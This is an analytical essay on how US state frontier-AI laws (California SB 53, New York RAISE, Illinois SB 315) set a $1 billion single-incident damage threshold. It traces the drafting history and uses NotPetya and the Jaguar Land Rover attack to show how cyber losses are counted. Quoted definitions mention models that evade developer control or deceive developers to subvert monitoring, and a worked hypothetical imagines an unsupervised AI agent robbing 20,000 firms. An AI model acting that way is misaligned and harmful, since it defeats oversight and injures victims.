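# Monetary damage thresholds and the counting of dispersed cyber losses in AI legislation

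## The damage thresholds and the terms they turn on

A damage threshold in AI legislation is the dollar amount above which the law treats harm from an AI model as catastrophic. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage to property from a single incident. That rule is easy to apply to a warehouse fire or a dam failure, but harder to apply to computer crime, because one flaw in a widely used program can let the same intruder into thousands of businesses, none of which loses anything close to $1 billion.

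California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill with a lower dollar figure and a looser counting rule. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the new law requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not make these companies liable for damage their models cause, and it creates no emergency power to shut down a model when losses exceed a billion dollars.

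The threshold therefore determines which dangers companies must study and disclose, and which disasters they must report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks on which to base later policy. That evidence will mostly exclude harm that falls outside the definition.

### The California definition

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the statute.

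The act describes the risk as "foreseeable and material" but attaches no probability to it. One company's risk team might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ten-billion-dollar attack material, while another's might consider it negligible. The act allows for such differences because its ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

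Material contribution is the causal link between the model and the harm, but the model need not be the only cause or even the main one. The act gives no test for how large the model's contribution must be. A related exclusion covers harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This mostly restates the requirement, since an attacking model will nearly always work through other software, such as scanners, remote-access tools, or the victim's own systems.

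The damage must exceed $1 billion. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity does not count, so the total excludes a drop in share price after a breach. It is hard to say how much of a victim's losses are damage to property when they include lost sales, staff overtime and ransom payments.

The list of qualifying conduct narrows the definition more than the dollar figure might suggest. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Helping a person is therefore enough under the weapons clause but not under the cyberattack clause.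 If a human hacker directs a billion-dollar attack and has a model write the code, the harm does not fit the cyberattack clause, however much the model contributed. It would have to qualify another way, for instance because the model had evaded its developer's control.

Finally, the definition excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk from information that a model outputs if people could already get substantially the same information from a public source other than an AI model of this general kind.

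Short summaries of the definition tend to leave out part of it, often the part that matters for cyber losses, so the statutes are the safer guide. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the casualty figure as "50 or more" and lists the harm totals and the kinds of conduct as separate alternatives. Under that reading, an unsupervised cyberattack would qualify whatever it cost. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, refer to "economic damages", which is broader than property damage, and omit the single-incident requirement.

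### Three states, one wording

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The revision replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed it on March 27, 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

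The two later laws copy the California definition almost word for word. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* says "more than fifty people" and "more than one billion dollars"; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same figures in numerals. Both require the harm to come from a single incident, and both exclude lost equity value.

| State | Act | Property damage threshold | Takes effect | Time to report a critical safety incident |
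|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | More than $1 billion, single incident | January 1, 2026 | 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended by S. 8828 | More than $1 billion, single incident | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | More than $1 billion, single incident | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours |

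SB 53 names no starting date, so it follows California's default for ordinary statutes and takes effect on the January 1 after its passage. California counts its reporting deadline from the day a developer discovers the incident, while New York and Illinois start counting once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. All three states give a developer only 24 hours to report if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

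### Assessing a risk and totalling a loss

Most of these laws' requirements apply before any loss has occurred. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. When the company releases a model, it publishes a summary of those assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from its own internal use of its models. In each case, the company is forecasting whether its model could plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar event. It can do this with capability tests and a rough scenario, without records of actual losses.

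Adding up comes later, if it comes at all, when someone asks whether a critical safety incident has occurred. California recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), or their alteration or theft, if someone is killed or physically injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- a developer's loss of control over a model, if this kills or physically injures someone;
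- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Of the four kinds of reportable incident, only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized can depend on a dollar total. A deceptive model is reportable even if it causes no loss, and the other two kinds require death or injury. In practice, an attack that empties bank accounts but injures no one is reportable only if it meets the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a billion dollars in damage from a single incident.

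Even there the text is ambiguous. Suppose a developer had foreseen an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, the attack came, and defenders stopped it at $300 million. The more natural reading is that the risk did not materialise, because the damage never exceeded $1 billion. But one could argue that the risk materialised in part and that the $300 million is harm resulting from it.

The laws don't make anyone responsible for calculating the total loss. A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The report need not include a loss figure, though a developer relying on the monetary threshold could hardly explain why the incident qualifies without one. Developers would also struggle to calculate that figure, because they have records of how customers used a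 model, while victims and their insurers have the records of the losses. Members of the public may also file reports, and a victim or a security firm could presumably supply part of the total.

Singer and Phillips-Robins call the reporting threshold high and warn that more limited information could make it harder for governments to deal with later harms. In November 2026, Ziosi still treated some choices as open, including how California should triage the reports it receives.

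### Where one incident ends

The codified definitions, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, cover twelve terms, from "affiliate" to "property". They do not define "cyberattack", and they include "incident" only as part of "critical safety incident", a category of reportable event with no boundary in time, place or number of victims. The New York and Illinois lists have the same two gaps.

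The gap matters much more for some kinds of harm than for others. Dispersed loss is harm from many separate intrusions or frauds, each causing damage far below the threshold. Cascading loss spreads from one attack to further victims through infected networks, shared suppliers or customers. Both can add up to billions of dollars, but only cascading losses are already linked by a common attack.

Suppose one criminal group uses an AI agent to break into 20,000 small firms through the same software flaw over nine months. The average loss is $60,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. Assume that the agent runs on a frontier model, that the model's contribution is material, and that all the losses count as property damage. The conduct is a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so the case meets every part of the definition except the requirement of a single incident.

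NotPetya, by contrast, spread by itself from network to network within hours, and a few multinational companies bore very large losses. Attackers had released the malware in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Although it had victims in many countries, NotPetya is fairly easy to call a single incident because the damage came from one release and happened in one burst.

The campaign against the small firms exceeds the threshold by $200 million if it counts as one incident. If each break-in is a separate incident, the typical one reaches 0.006 percent of the threshold, and the group could rob a million firms at that rate without causing a catastrophic harm as the statute defines it. Most groupings in between also fall short. At the average loss, at least 16,667 of the 20,000 break-ins must belong to the same incident for the total to exceed $1 billion. If the group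 pauses halfway and an official treats the two halves as separate attacks, each half totals $600 million and neither qualifies. If the losses are counted by month, each month's total is about $133 million.

Even on the generous reading, the small losses become reportable only once their total passes $1 billion, which at a steady pace takes seven and a half months. If somebody cuts the agent off at the end of the seventh month, the total stops at about $933 million and nothing is reportable.

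The wording offers some support for both readings. "Single" must exclude some groupings, or the legislature had no reason to write it, and the statute refers to "a cyberattack" in the singular. But the incident is one "involving" a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can last for months. One group using one agent to exploit one flaw looks much like one course of conduct. SB 53 also requires liberal construction to effectuate its purposes, which, according to the legislature's findings, include prompt notice to public authorities of ongoing and emerging risks. On the text alone, treating the campaign in this example as a single incident seems defensible. That reading would be much weaker if the agent had used a dozen unrelated flaws, or if several groups had rented the same agent.

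New York could officially clarify the terms of its damage threshold sooner than California. New York's Department of Financial Services, through the new office that administers the act, may adopt rules to implement it as needed. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's act gives its agency no such broad power. California does require a yearly review of some definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, but the mandatory list includes only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the billion-dollar threshold or the term "single incident".

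Until a regulator or a court settles whether losses are counted by campaign or by victim, developers make that choice themselves when they forecast risks. A company that counts by campaign has to ask whether its model could run the attack on the 20,000 firms, while one that counts by victim can leave that scenario out of its catastrophic-risk assessment because no single small firm could lose a billion dollars.

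## How successive drafts came to count one incident at a time

SB 1047, the July 2025 version of SB 53, and the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 all let losses from several connected attacks count together. By September 5, 2025, California's legislators had narrowed the definition in SB 53 to a single incident. The laws of New York and Illinois and the leading federal bill now also count losses one incident at a time.

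The table compares only how the state versions treat harm measured in money. Each version also had a separate test for deaths or mass casualties.

| Version | Sum | Unit of counting | Type of loss | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 8, 2024 | At least $500 million | Cyberattacks: "a single incident or multiple related incidents". Autonomous crime: no unit stated | Damage; cyberattacks must hit critical infrastructure | Model can enable harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it |
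| SB 1047, June 2024 committee text | At least $500 million, rising with inflation | As in April, slightly reworded | As in April | "Caused or enabled" |
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | At least $500 million, rising with inflation | Cyberattacks: "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". Autonomous crime: no unit stated | As in April | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | At least $1 billion | No limit to one incident | "Damages to rights in money or property" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
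| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Damage to "rights in money or property" | "Materially contribute" |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 16, 2025 | More than $1 billion | As on July 8 | Damage to, or loss of, property | "Materially contribute" |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and as signed | More than $1 billion | Single incident | Damage to, or loss of, property, except lost equity value | "Materially contribute" |
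| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026; Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than $1 billion | Single incident | As in SB 53 as signed | "Materially contribute" |

### Related attacks under SB 1047

The April 8, 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had two tests stated in dollars. One covered at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The other covered the same amount of damage by a model that autonomously did something that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it. This second test did not mention incidents, so it did not rule out adding up the damage from everything the model had done.

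The bill did not define "related". Two break-ins might be related because one group carried out both, because both used the same software flaw, or because the same model ran both. Still, the phrase allowed losses from more than one event to be counted together.

The cyberattack test also covered only critical infrastructure, meaning systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. A power company would qualify, but most of the 20,000 small firms in the earlier example would not, however closely related the attacks on them were. Their $1.2 billion in losses could have counted only under the autonomous-crime test.

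In June 2024 an Assembly committee rewrote the definition but still allowed damage to be added up across incidents. The text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) covers damage "occurring either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The committee also limited the autonomous-crime test to serious or violent felonies, which in California are mostly crimes such as murder, robbery and arson. A model that broke into thousands of small firms would probably have met neither test.

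The June amendments also changed the causal link. The April version counted a harm only if it would be much harder to cause without a covered model. The committee worried that if a robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that a person with a knife could have done the same. The bill's author and sponsors said the clause was meant only for information that people could easily find elsewhere. So the committee switched to harms "caused or enabled" by a model and wrote a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information.

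Under the abandoned April test, whether a model had made dispersed losses "significantly" easier to cause would have depended on whether someone looked at one break-in or the whole campaign. Criminals broke into small firms long before language models existed, so a developer could have argued that any one intrusion was not much harder without a model. That argument would have been weaker for a campaign of break-ins at 20,000 firms in nine months.

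The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed the two houses of the California Legislature on August 28 and 29, 2024. Its cyberattack test applied to a model that conducted "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, or gave precise instructions for one. The word "related" had been removed, and the text no longer required any likeness between the incidents. The attacks were now linked by the model that conducted them or supplied the instructions, which, if anything, made them easier to add together.

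The final autonomous-crime test was broad again, covering any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, provided the model acted with limited human oversight and the result was death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The campaign against the small firms would very likely have qualified. At $60,000 a firm, it would have reached $500 million with the 8,334th victim, less than four months after it began.

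The final text of SB 1047 required that a model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer from late in the bill's life, predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have done the harm without it. The bill did not use that phrase. On this reading, a developer could avoid liability by showing that the attacker would have done the same harm with a rival's model. SB 53 uses "materially contribute", which does not on its face allow that defence, so the causal test may have become easier to meet even as the counting rule became stricter.

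SB 53 omits two more features of SB 1047. One was a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, which might have let officials treat an unusual pattern of losses as critical harm. The other was a yearly adjustment for inflation, due to start in 2026. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed, so if prices rise by 3 percent a year, it will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years.

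### SB 53 in the summer of 2025

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 after the veto. Its July draft covered more harm spread over many victims than SB 1047 had. The July 8 text set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing.

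The July bill already included the words "single incident", as one of three alternatives alongside a scheme and a course of conduct. In ordinary usage, a scheme is a plan that someone may carry out through many separate acts, and a course of conduct is a pattern of acts over time. One group using one agent to rob small firms through one flaw for nine months fits both descriptions.

The July draft also dropped the limit to critical infrastructure. Its list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so an attack on a dentist's office now counted as much as one on a power company. The definition no longer referred to effects in California.

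The word "assist" also broadened the July draft. SB 1047 covered a model's help to a human attacker only if the model provided precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The July draft covered help with any kind of cyberattack. It would have applied to a scheme in which gang members directed the work themselves and used a model to write their code, if losses from the whole scheme exceeded $1 billion and the model had materially contributed.

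A second provision would have covered some smaller losses. The July list of critical safety incidents included loss of control of a model resulting in death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. A developer would have had to report losing control of a model that then emptied a single company's bank account. By September, legislators had removed damage to money and property from this provision.

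The committee's July 16 amendments replaced damage to "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property, which they defined as tangible or intangible. They also lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, but kept the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee did not separately explain the new property wording, which was among its "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

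The change may have affected which losses counted. Money in a bank account is intangible property on any ordinary reading, so stolen funds probably still counted. Income that a victim lost because its systems were down is harder to describe as property that someone damaged or took, and was somewhat easier to count as a right in money.

Between July 16 and September 5, drafters removed the reference to a scheme or course of conduct, so that the harm had to arise from a single incident. They also excluded lost equity value during those weeks. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on September 11, includes the new definition in its summary of the bill, but its commentary still uses the older description of the threshold as damage to "rights in money or property".

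The September text also removed "assist" and added the requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight. For dispersed losses, these changes may matter as much as the counting rule. A gang that directs its own attacks now falls outside the cyberattack clause no matter how its victims' losses are counted, so restoring "course of conduct" to the statute would not bring it back in.

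The removal of the critical infrastructure limit stayed in the bill. SB 1047's cyberattack test covered a series of attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers attacks on anyone, but only when a single incident does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition was therefore widened to include small firms, but a few weeks later the bill lost the rule that would have combined their losses to reach the threshold.

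### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill's definition of critical harm did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The definition covered at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property" that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. If a person had used the model to do the harm, the test was whether the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm.

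The amendment that Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the 2025 wording with California's. The 2025 text did not limit losses to one incident, so nobody would have had to decide where one incident ended before adding up the small firms' $1.2 billion. The amended act requires that decision first. The amendment also narrowed the type of loss from rights in money or property to property alone, and excluded lost equity value. However, it broadened the casualty provision by lowering the threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50.

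Hochul had presented the agreement in December 2025 as building on California's framework, so that the two states would share a benchmark. That is a reason to copy California's whole definition, but it has little bearing on whether one incident is a better unit than several. New York also gave up a broader rule its own legislature had already passed.

Illinois adopted the California wording in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and had no earlier definition to replace. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill of the same month, likewise defines catastrophic risk partly as more than $1 billion in damage to property from a single incident. The most likely common source of this wording is an edit that California's legislators made in about seven weeks, so the agreement among these texts is weaker evidence of a considered judgment than it might appear.

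### The reasons on record

The committees that examined SB 1047 gave no reason for the $500 million figure when they discussed the definition. Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the necessary level of harm only as "substantial". The same analysis quotes Wiener at some length on why the bill used 10^26 computing operations to decide which models it covered. He said the figure was above the largest models then in existence, and that tests of those models had shown warning signs. Nobody offered a comparable explanation for the damage figure, whether based on past attacks, insurance losses or the size of the state's economy.

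One supporter of the bill, the Future of Life Institute, told the Senate committee that $500 million was "remarkably high" and would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked Wiener to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

The practical objection is a good one, because a test can show whether a model is able to break into a certain kind of system, but not how many systems criminals will attack, how long each will be down, or what the owners will lose. To turn the test result into a dollar figure, a developer has to invent a scenario, and the figure depends heavily on how many victims the scenario includes. In reply, the committee reported Wiener's argument that the largest models needed reasonable guardrails because their future capabilities were unknown, which supports having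 the bill but does not explain the sum.

The choice of $1 billion is only slightly better documented. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". This explains why the sum should be large, but it would equally justify $300 million or $5 billion. It does not explain why the figure had doubled since SB 1047, or why the committee halved the casualty figure in the same round of amendments but left the dollar figure unchanged.

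The veto does not explain the increase either. In the passages that the committee quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large and expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and lacked a basis in empirical analysis. He did not complain that $500 million was too low. Meanwhile, the consequences attached to the threshold became much lighter. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The threshold rose anyway, although a high threshold is easier to justify for a ban than for a duty to report.

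The single-incident rule, at least, has a visible cause. In July 2025 a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's definition contradictory because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and said this meant "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The coalition also wanted developers' safety plans to concentrate on fewer kinds of risk, and suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, among other things.

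The charge of contradiction is weak because the three terms were alternatives, and a statute may list overlapping alternatives. But the coalition was right about scope, since a developer that must consider every scheme its model could contribute to has far more to assess than one that only has to consider single events.

By September, the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" had been deleted from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then explained that legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions". Its list of changes includes the lost-equity exclusion but not this deletion. In its September letter, as the committee quotes it, the coalition thanks Wiener for recent improvements and no longer raises the point. Wiener most likely agreed to the deletion to reduce opposition,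 though the committee does not say so. The committee does not consider in either of its two analyses how the deletion would affect the treatment of losses spread over thousands of victims.

The drafting history favours a narrower reading of the statute, although the wording alone leaves room to treat the nine-month campaign as a single incident. Courts often infer from a deletion that the legislature did not want what it took out, and the deleted phrase, "course of conduct", would have covered the campaign. A developer could argue that the legislature considered that phrase and chose "single incident" instead. Someone arguing for the broader reading could reply that the legislature deleted the phrase because the coalition had called it contradictory, and that removing a supposed drafting error need not change the meaning. But the coalition had also complained about scope, which makes it hard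 to believe that everyone involved saw the edit as merely correcting an error.

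## Loss accounts of large attacks and which losses the statutes count

Most of the cost of a large cyberattack is lost business rather than broken equipment. SB 53 counts only damage to, or loss of, property, which may or may not include the income a factory loses while it is idle. If lost income counts, NotPetya in 2017 and the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 both far exceed the $1 billion threshold. If it does not, the published losses from NotPetya probably fall short, and those from Jaguar Land Rover almost certainly do.

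### The parts of a loss

After a serious attack, a company first pays staff and outside specialists to trace the intrusion, reinstall machines, restore data from backups and replace whatever they cannot save. These costs are the easiest to document because they appear as invoices and overtime, but they are hard to estimate from outside the company. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major attacks, has identified a need for better ways to predict what a business will spend on rebuilding its IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*.

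Business interruption is usually a larger loss, but it has to be estimated because there is no invoice for it. An accountant estimates what the company would have sold without the attack, subtracts what it did sell and the costs it avoided, and adds anything extra it spent to keep operating. Suppose a factory normally sells $10 million of goods a week and spends $6 million of that on materials. If it stops for three weeks, it loses $30 million in sales but avoids buying $18 million of materials, so it loses $12 million in income. The loss is smaller if customers wait and place the same orders a month later. Companies often publish only the lost sales, which can make an attack look more expensive than it was.

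Some victims also pay a ransom. Legal costs can follow for years, as customers sue, regulators impose fines and the company notifies people whose data the attackers took. Other businesses also lose money, such as a supplier whose orders stop or a customer who cannot get parts. Those losses do not appear in the attacked company's accounts, so someone has to estimate them separately.

### How NotPetya spread, and what its victims reported

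On June 27, 2017, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released NotPetya through a backdoor they had planted in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for tax reporting. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the malware then spread without human help. One component, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows to reach other machines on a network. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked it that April.

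Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many firms put off updates for fear of disrupting their other software. NotPetya could spread from a single unpatched machine because a second tool, Mimikatz, took administrators' passwords from that machine's memory, and NotPetya used them to enter computers that did have the patch. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

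The malware displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes, so paying would not have recovered the files. The loss accounts therefore consist almost entirely of restoration costs and lost business.

Crosignani and his co-authors searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit directly. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia and organisations without public shares, including government agencies and hospitals, which left eight companies.

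| Company | Reported loss | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and remediation |
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at TNT Express, its European delivery business, and restoration of systems |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, IT restoration and extraordinary costs |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million for forensic work and restoring networks; the rest attributed to lost sales |
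| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Halted production, shipping and invoicing; no split |
| Nuance | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue, $24 million in restoration |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Delayed sales; costs of outside experts, promotions and substitute production |
| WPP | $15 million | Cost before insurance; no split |
| **Total** | **$1,817 million** | |

The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and it lost only 20 percent of its volume because it handled most of its operations manually. Beiersdorf, the German maker of skin-care products, said that €35 million of sales had shifted from the second quarter to the third. That is close to the full $43 million loss listed for the company, so much of that loss may have been revenue that arrived late.

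Merck's published figure of $670 million looks more solid but has its own difficulties. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, the drug company's annual report to US regulators, lists about $260 million in sales it could not fulfil that year and about $285 million in manufacturing and remediation expenses, after subtracting $45 million from insurers. Merck also borrowed doses of its vaccine Gardasil 9 from a US government stockpile, which reduced its 2017 sales by $125 million. These three amounts add up to exactly $670 million, so they are very likely the source of the published figure.

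Only part of the vaccine item belongs in the total, since Merck blamed higher than expected demand as well as the shutdown. The insurance money should probably be added back, because a payout changes who bears the damage without reducing it. Merck also expected to lose another $200 million of sales in 2018. Adding that gives $870 million, the figure in the journalist Andy Greenberg's 2018 account of NotPetya for *Wired*. In a later court case against its insurers, Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, which exceeds the SB 53 threshold even without counting any other victim's losses.

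Saint-Gobain, the French building-materials group, is missing from the table because Crosignani and his co-authors lacked data on its supply chain from before the attack. In July 2017 the company estimated that the attack would cut its sales for the year by up to €250 million and its operating income by about €80 million. Greenberg's list puts its loss at $384 million, which is about the sum of the two amounts at the August 2018 exchange rate. If the figure was calculated that way, it counts part of the loss twice, because the €80 million is what remains of the lost sales after subtracting the costs the company saved.

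Greenberg is also the usual source for the claim that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. He attributed the figure to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to him. The companies he lists account for about $2.3 billion of the total, and he gives no breakdown of the rest. Later accounts, such as one by the security firm Aviatrix, repeat the total without adding support for it.

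Company reports account for less than a quarter of the $10 billion. The eight firms' $1.8 billion, Saint-Gobain's $384 million and Merck's expected 2018 losses come to about $2.4 billion. Ukrainian ministries, banks and businesses, along with hospitals and private firms elsewhere, bore some of the remainder. The White House may also have included losses further along the supply chain. The $10 billion could well be right, but anyone who had to prove it to a regulator would have only one official's confirmation and incomplete company accounts.

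### Losses passed to customers

Crosignani and his co-authors studied companies that NotPetya never infected but that bought from companies it did. They matched customer and supplier relationships from FactSet Revere, a database of almost a million such links between large firms, with company balance sheets. This let them compare profits at the affected customers, before and after the attack, with profits at similar firms that had not depended on the eight victims.

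The customers' profits fell significantly. A conservative estimate put their combined loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported. The losses were concentrated among customers that had few other suppliers in the same industry or bought specialised goods or services. This pattern supports the view that the outages caused the losses, because customers who could easily switch suppliers should have suffered less.

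The study found no significant effect on the victims' own suppliers or on the customers of the affected customers. Many affected customers maintained investment and employment by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit lines at higher interest rates. Afterwards they were more likely to find new suppliers and to drop the ones that NotPetya had hit.

The $7.3 billion is a statistical estimate based on a difference in average profits across many firms, not a total of claims, so it cannot establish how much any particular customer lost. The paper first appeared in July 2020, three years after the attack, whereas California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

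*Pirates without Borders* (Gofman, 2020), a conference commentary on the study of the same name, distinguishes three ways such losses spread. An attacked firm may buy and sell less, it may offer its customers less credit while asking its suppliers for more, or the trouble may pass through connected computer systems. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the multinationals through connected systems, but the $7.3 billion in losses fell on firms whose own computers may have worked perfectly. For an account of property damage, whether a firm's own computers were harmed matters more than the size of the sum.

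### Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer and Co-op

In late August 2025 an attack forced Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its IT systems and stop production at its British plants. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The Centre's model gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion.

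Computer Weekly reports that Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was unable to comment, so an outside team of four to six people, led by two actuaries, spent more than a month producing the £1.9bn estimate from public data and conversations with firms in the supply chain. Five experts then tested the result in a half-day workshop. The estimate includes incident response and IT rebuilding, as well as business interruption at JLR and in its supply chain. It excludes any ransom (TechRadar, *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history*) and losses at JLR's operations, suppliers and dealers abroad (Reeves, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn*).

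Production fell by about 5,000 vehicles a week during the five-week shutdown, and BusinessCloud reports an estimated loss to JLR of £108 million a week. Over five weeks that comes to £540 million, a little over a quarter of the £1.9 billion total. The rest includes JLR's losses during its slow return to full production, which the Centre assumed would last until January 2026, and the losses of suppliers, dealers, logistics companies and local businesses around the plants. JLR bears more than half of the total, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

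Suppliers suffered more in this attack than in the NotPetya study, perhaps because a carmaker that stops for five weeks doesn't need parts in the meantime. Some suppliers' owners reportedly took out personal loans to keep their businesses going. The attack also disrupted payments for work already done. Jaguar Land Rover said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had increased its capacity for processing invoices and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. A late payment can ruin a small firm, but the money is not lost, so an estimate should count the cost of the delay but not the unpaid invoice.

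Wells (2025), reporting the Centre's findings for the insurance trade, attributes virtually all of the estimated JLR loss to operational disruption rather than damaged systems. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true cost could be far higher if the attackers had stolen trade secrets and rivals exploited them, but he gave no evidence that this had happened. The law recognises trade secrets as intangible property, a status that is harder to claim for cars JLR never built.

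In the Centre's other large case, the size of the "event" depended partly on how much the victims had disclosed. Attackers disrupted two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, in April 2025. The Centre treated the attacks as a single event because one group was probably responsible for both, the companies disclosed them at nearly the same time, and the attackers used similar methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. The Centre left out an attack on Harrods that the same group had claimed, because too little was known about its cause and effects.

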